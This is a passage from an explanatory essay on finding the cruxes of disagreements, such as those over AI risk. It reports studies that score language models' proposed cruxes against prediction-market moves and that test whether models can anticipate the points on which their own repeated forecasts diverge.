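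p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Ana's score would be 0.222 bits after a yes and 0.024 bits after a no. The average, weighted by her 20 percent chance of a yes, is 0.064 bits, which matches the value of information calculated directly. The score for a single crux can therefore be far from its value of information, but the average over many cruxes is a fair estimate of how well a model chooses them, provided the prices behave like consistent beliefs.

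The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. A crux that settled at a random moment in the window would have scored 0.007, because market prices are always moving. The other five models scored between 0.009 and 0.012, not significantly better than random timing. Choosing the moment of the largest price move in hindsight would have scored 0.129, but no forecaster could be expected to reach that.

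Newer models would probably do better, since scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90). The cruxes also had some use in forecasting. When Dai and colleagues told other models how the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 had turned out, the average squared error of those models' forecasts on the main questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

Small differences in wording had large effects on scores, even when two cruxes were about essentially the same issue. After jewels were stolen from the Louvre in 2025, one market was on whether any of them would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed as a crux whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October and the market moved at once, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored 0.002 because the charges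 came four days later, when traders already expected them.

Something similar happened in the adversarial collaboration. Participants thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median person in either group. METR's tests were the best available crux. So if an analyst reports only that two speakers' crux is "power-seeking", nobody can tell how much the answer would move either speaker until the analyst turns that topic into a question that could be answered yes or no.

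The market test also has limits, because other news may have moved the price in the same two days. And the price combines the judgments of many traders, so a question that moves it might not change a particular sceptic's or worrier's mind, as Claire's case illustrates.

### Cruxes named in advance and cruxes found afterwards

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict where its own reasoning will vary. They had a model forecast the same event many times and defined a crux as a factual question that the forecasts disagree on and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to predict these cruxes without seeing the forecasts.

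In one experiment, a small GPT model read scouting reports on the teams in an American college basketball tournament and forecast 59 games, nine times each. In the other, a small GPT model with web search forecast 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, about 30 times each. For every pair of forecasts, a model listed the factual questions on which the two differed. Reber and colleagues then grouped cruxes that amounted to the same question and counted the share of groups that contained both predicted and discovered cruxes.

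The overlap between the lists needs a baseline because it depends on how the cruxes happen to group. Suppose each list has two cruxes and the four form two groups of two. If each group contains cruxes from only one list, the overlap is zero. Randomly shuffling the list labels would give each group a two-in-three chance of containing one crux from each list, so the overlap expected by chance is 67 percent. An overlap below the baseline means that the lists are about systematically different questions.

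| Method compared with the cruxes found across many forecasts | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cruxes named in advance, basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Cruxes named in advance, Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Cruxes read off one forecast, basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Cruxes read off one forecast, Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ over whether free throws would decide the result. They actually differed over details such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predicted crux sounds like a commentator's pre-game remark and misses the details that someone's reasoning happened to depend on.

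Vagueness explains only part of the failure. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes, the gap between the overlap and the baseline shrank by about a third, but only because the baseline fell while the overlap stayed at about 17 percent. The result also held at least in direction for three other families of models. In the Metaculus experiment, the model that named cruxes in advance had not seen the web pages that the forecasts used, so it may have missed some cruxes for lack of information, but in the basketball experiment it had read all the reports.

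Reading a single finished forecast worked better than predicting in advance. For the Metaculus events, the cruxes from one forecast overlapped with the full set about as much as a random sample would. For the basketball games, they did slightly worse than a random sample and covered only 29 percent of the cruxes found across all nine forecasts.

### From forecasts to a transcript

An analyst who names a speaker's crux from one interview is in much the same position as a model that reads one forecast. The interview shows which premises the speaker mentioned that day, but not which of them the speaker would drop under pressure or which unmentioned premise would take their place. LeCun gave The Hub several reasons for calm in one conversation, and readers of the Munk Debate picked different ones as the crux. Reber and colleagues' results suggest that even a careful analyst would find some of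 the real cruxes and miss many others. Cruxes named in advance did poorly, which is also some reason to doubt the lists that people write before an argument starts, including those that CFAR asks its participants to draw up on their own.

The inference is indirect. Reber and colleagues studied how one model's answers vary when it repeats a task, but two people who disagree about AI have different knowledge, training and friends, and a person can't answer the same question afresh nine times. People may also understand their own reasoning better than small language models understand theirs. The study used basketball games and news questions that would soon be settled, while a debate about extinction has no result to check against.

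The overlap also doesn't show that the discovered cruxes matter more. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, and they say it is untested whether the gap would remain if cruxes were weighted by their value of information. Whether Iowa State forced 23 turnovers may have barely affected the forecast. A model that named free throws in advance could have picked the better question to investigate, even though its own forecasts never disagreed about it.

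A debate has one advantage over a single interview, which is that two people reason about the same claim and the analyst can look for points where they diverge. This is closer to comparing a pair of forecasts. In the basketball experiment, two forecasts of the same game yielded about four distinct cruxes on average, and nine forecasts yielded 28, with no sign that the number was levelling off.
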